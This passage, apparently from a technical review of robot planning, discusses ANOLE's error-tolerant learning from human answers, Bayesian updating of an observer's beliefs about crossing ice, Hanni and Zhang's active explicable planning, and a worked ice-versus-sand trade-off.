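which counts the ways to make no error, one error or two errors. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has a score of 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. One that predicted it wrongly has only one permitted error left and a score of 1 + 9 = 10. ANOLE looks for a question that will greatly reduce the total score of the pool whichever answer the rater gives.

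Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 18 candidates with certainty if up to two answers may be wrong, compared with 1,024 if raters never make mistakes. There are 1,024 possible patterns of ten answers, and each candidate needs 56 of them to allow for two errors.

On six standard sets of simulated robot tasks, ANOLE adapted better than simpler methods when each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. At this rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong about a third of the time, so the guarantee often fails. When all the answers were correct, a method that discarded candidates after one error did as well as ANOLE. In a test with human answers, 6.2% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, more than two of ten answers would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

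In that test, the researchers gave the participant a goal and asked which of two simplified drawings of the agent's path fitted the goal better, so the test did not measure what people themselves wanted. Hejna and Sadigh's method also learned from preferences, so neither study tested expectations.

ANOLE could be a good fit for expectations if each candidate described a type of observer instead of a task. One type might fear ice and another might distrust the brakes. Ren and colleagues warn that their method cannot handle changed dynamics, but here only the observer's belief about the dynamics would need to change. The designer would still have to collect answers from many earlier observers or invent their beliefs. An observer whose belief is not among the candidates would get the closest match, which might be poor.

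### An observer who keeps watching

Even for one person and one task, the surrogate can become outdated. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% probability that the agent has only a 50% chance of crossing ice safely, and a 20% probability that it has a 95% chance. By Bayes' rule, three safe crossings reduce the first probability from 80% to 37%, and six reduce it to 8%. A surrogate fitted to her earlier answers would still penalise the agent for choosing the ice.

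In *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) criticise earlier planners for treating expectations as known and static. Their planner uses a Bayesian model to predict how the person's beliefs will change and chooses its plan accordingly. They expected the resulting plans to be more efficient and more explicable than those of earlier methods. In a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, they found that the model captured people's changing beliefs. Their longer paper, *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), also reports more efficient explicable plans.

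The choice between ice and sand shows how a plan can improve on both counts. With λ = 3, the combined objective is 4.4 points for sand and 3.2 for ice, so an EPS agent that always takes the same route chooses sand. But suppose that after six crossings of the ice, the observer fully expects the agent to take it and knows how reliable it is. The agent gives up at most 1.2 points per run over those six runs, or about 7 in total. From then on the ice is worth 9.5 points per run, 5.1 more than the sand was at the start, so two more runs make up for the loss.

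This works only if the same person watches the robot often enough and learns from what she sees. A passer-by who sees it once would only be surprised.
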